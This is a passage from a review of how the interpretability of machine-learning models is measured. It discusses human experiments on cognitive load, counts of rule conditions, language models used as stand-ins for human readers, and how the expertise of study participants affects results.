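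*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sufficient conditions help people make decisions. In the experiment, 300 online workers predicted either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an anchor, a rule nearly sufficient for that prediction. The AI's predictions made people more accurate about income but not about reoffending. Adding the anchor made no significant difference to accuracy on either task, though with 50 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

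Alufaisan and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that people who predict an AI's output well may not make better decisions with its help. If so, the form that is easier to work through in a forward simulation experiment may not be the one that leads to better decisions.

### When measures of load disagree

Time, errors and self-report can each suggest a different answer about which model is easier. In the 2019 experiment by Slack and colleagues, people spent much less time on the second question, in which one number had changed, than on the first, whichever of the three models they were using. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people reasoned about the change instead of starting again. That fits the results for the tree, where people were as accurate on the second question as on the first. With the neural network, however, their answers to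 the second question were no better than guesses, so some of them may have been quick because they had given up.

A slow answer is also ambiguous, because the reader may be confused or may be checking carefully. Careful checking may explain why people in one of the 2018 experiments about aliens were slower but more accurate when a rule set had more new concepts.

People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were a quarter of a point more confident in their model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Yet both groups departed from their model's predictions by the same amount. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

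Researchers who run load studies can answer part of this objection by using several measures and by analysing response times only for correct answers, as the alien experiments did. That removes most of the quick guesses, but people who struggled and people who took care can both give slow, correct answers. A result is more convincing when the measures agree, as they did in the 2016 comparison of decision sets and decision lists. When they disagree, the most important measure depends on how the model will be used, since response time may matter most to a nurse on a busy ward and accuracy to someone auditing a model.

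Papers that count rules or conditions avoid these disagreements because they don't test people. But a short description can be hard to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those that lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions have few conditions, so they would count as very simple by this measure.

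Krishnamoorthy, who linked the number of rules that fire to cognitive load, accepts that the paper's counts of conditions measure a model's structure and not human effort. The counts can also rank methods differently depending on whether the reader wants to check the whole model or one prediction. One of the methods tested, the explainable boosting machine, adds up curves for single variables and some pairs of variables. Across 12 datasets, its whole models had an average of 13,597 units to inspect, about 189 times the average of 72 for Krishnamoorthy's own method. For a single prediction, it averaged 28.7 units, slightly fewer than the 30.0 for Krishnamoorthy's method.

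Counts are still useful because they are easy to compute, they don't depend on who takes part, and very large differences between them are informative even without a user study. Krishnamoorthy argues that a person can read a model with 75 conditions in full but would need software to inspect one with 1,247. The argument is much weaker for small differences, such as the scores of 8 and 11 for the two referral models, because we can't tell from a count how many conditions take as much work as one addition.

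### Language models in place of readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model in place of a human reader. They give this simulator some explanations of another model, then have it predict that model's output for new cases. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that simulators can predict well while making little use of the explanations.

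The models being explained were text classifiers, which sorted, for example, film reviews by whether they were positive or biographies by profession. Four fairly small language models acted as simulators. In the fullest version of the test, a simulator was given 20 texts with the classifier's answers and explanations of those answers, and then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new texts without explanations. Some explanations described concepts that the classifier had learned, some showed how much each word had contributed, and some gave reasons in ordinary sentences. Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the true answer would therefore score 50 per cent.

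Three of the four simulators scored between about 64 and 68 per cent on average, with or without explanations. Concept-based explanations generally added one to three percentage points, and the other two kinds added less or nothing. The fourth simulator did worse with explanations. On average, a simulator gave the same answer for 77 to 90 per cent of texts under any two versions of the test, even when one version contained no examples or explanations.

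The results for one set of film reviews suggest why. When the simulators had no examples to learn from, they gave the true answer more than 90 per cent of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's answers. In a separate test, telling one simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers even where it disagreed with them generally lowered its scores.

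An earlier study had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that a simulator had to work out what each label stood for. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They tested a dummy explanation that only named the category, such as "surgeon", which revealed what the label meant without describing how the classifier worked. When the labels hid the category names, this dummy beat every real explanation method and scored 13.8 percentage points higher than no explanation.

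A simulator given the referral rules could take a similar shortcut. It might use prior medical knowledge to refer a patient with low oxygen, whatever the rules said. Testing people on invented aliens guarded against the same shortcut. Poché and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge, testing more of the classifier's errors, and comparing several simulators. They also recommend that every test that hides the category names include a dummy explanation like theirs.

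The method has some support, because the study broadly reproduced the earlier study's ranking of explanation methods, and three of the simulators agreed on about 85 per cent of predictions. But they would also agree if all three were solving the task themselves. The study didn't test rule-based models. Its simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. But a stronger model would be no better as a measure of human load, because the fact that it can add five signed decimals without a mistake doesn't show how hard a person would find the same sum.

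### Students, paid participants and experts

Most people in these experiments were students or paid online workers. They usually spent a few minutes on a small model, often about an invented subject. Someone who audits a model for a hospital or a bank knows the subject, may have days to do the work, and may have to read hundreds of conditions.

How well people know a subject may affect which models they find easy to understand. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models built from two datasets. The students found larger models more understandable for data on labour, which they probably knew something about, and smaller models more understandable for data on contact lenses, which they probably knew less about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and attributes helped the students follow the decision when they knew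 the subject.

Little evidence comes from experts, but some of it bears directly on rules and weights. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Kononenko found in 1993 that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The doctors preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it. In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač found that medical experts considered rules more plausible when the rules came with supporting facts that weren't needed to make the prediction.

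Both results concern what doctors would accept, and don't show that weights are easier to work with. They suggest that a rule can be sufficient for a model's answer and still leave out much of what a doctor wants to know. A designer could keep the rule and print the supporting facts beside it, so the doctor sees more of the evidence without having to add it up. The clinicians in the more recent studies described earlier, 18 in one and 22 in the other, were not asked to look for faults in a whole model.

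Small invented tasks have the advantage of separating the form of a model from what people already know. A doctor given a set of medical rules may get the right answer without reading them, just as a language model may get it without using the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank tests with experts on real tasks above tests with lay people on simplified ones, but the simpler tests are cheaper and easier to control. Experts also have limited working memory, so a form that overloads students could overload them too.

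But experts may need less working memory to use the same model. A doctor who knows that fever and a stiff neck together can mean meningitis may remember them as one item, as people do with the letters CIA. Nobody can do this with the habits of an invented alien, so experiments on aliens may overstate how much a doctor has to keep in mind when using familiar rules. With the weighted table, a doctor who thinks of fever and stiff neck as one sign would have to separate them to add up the score, because the table lists them on separate rows.
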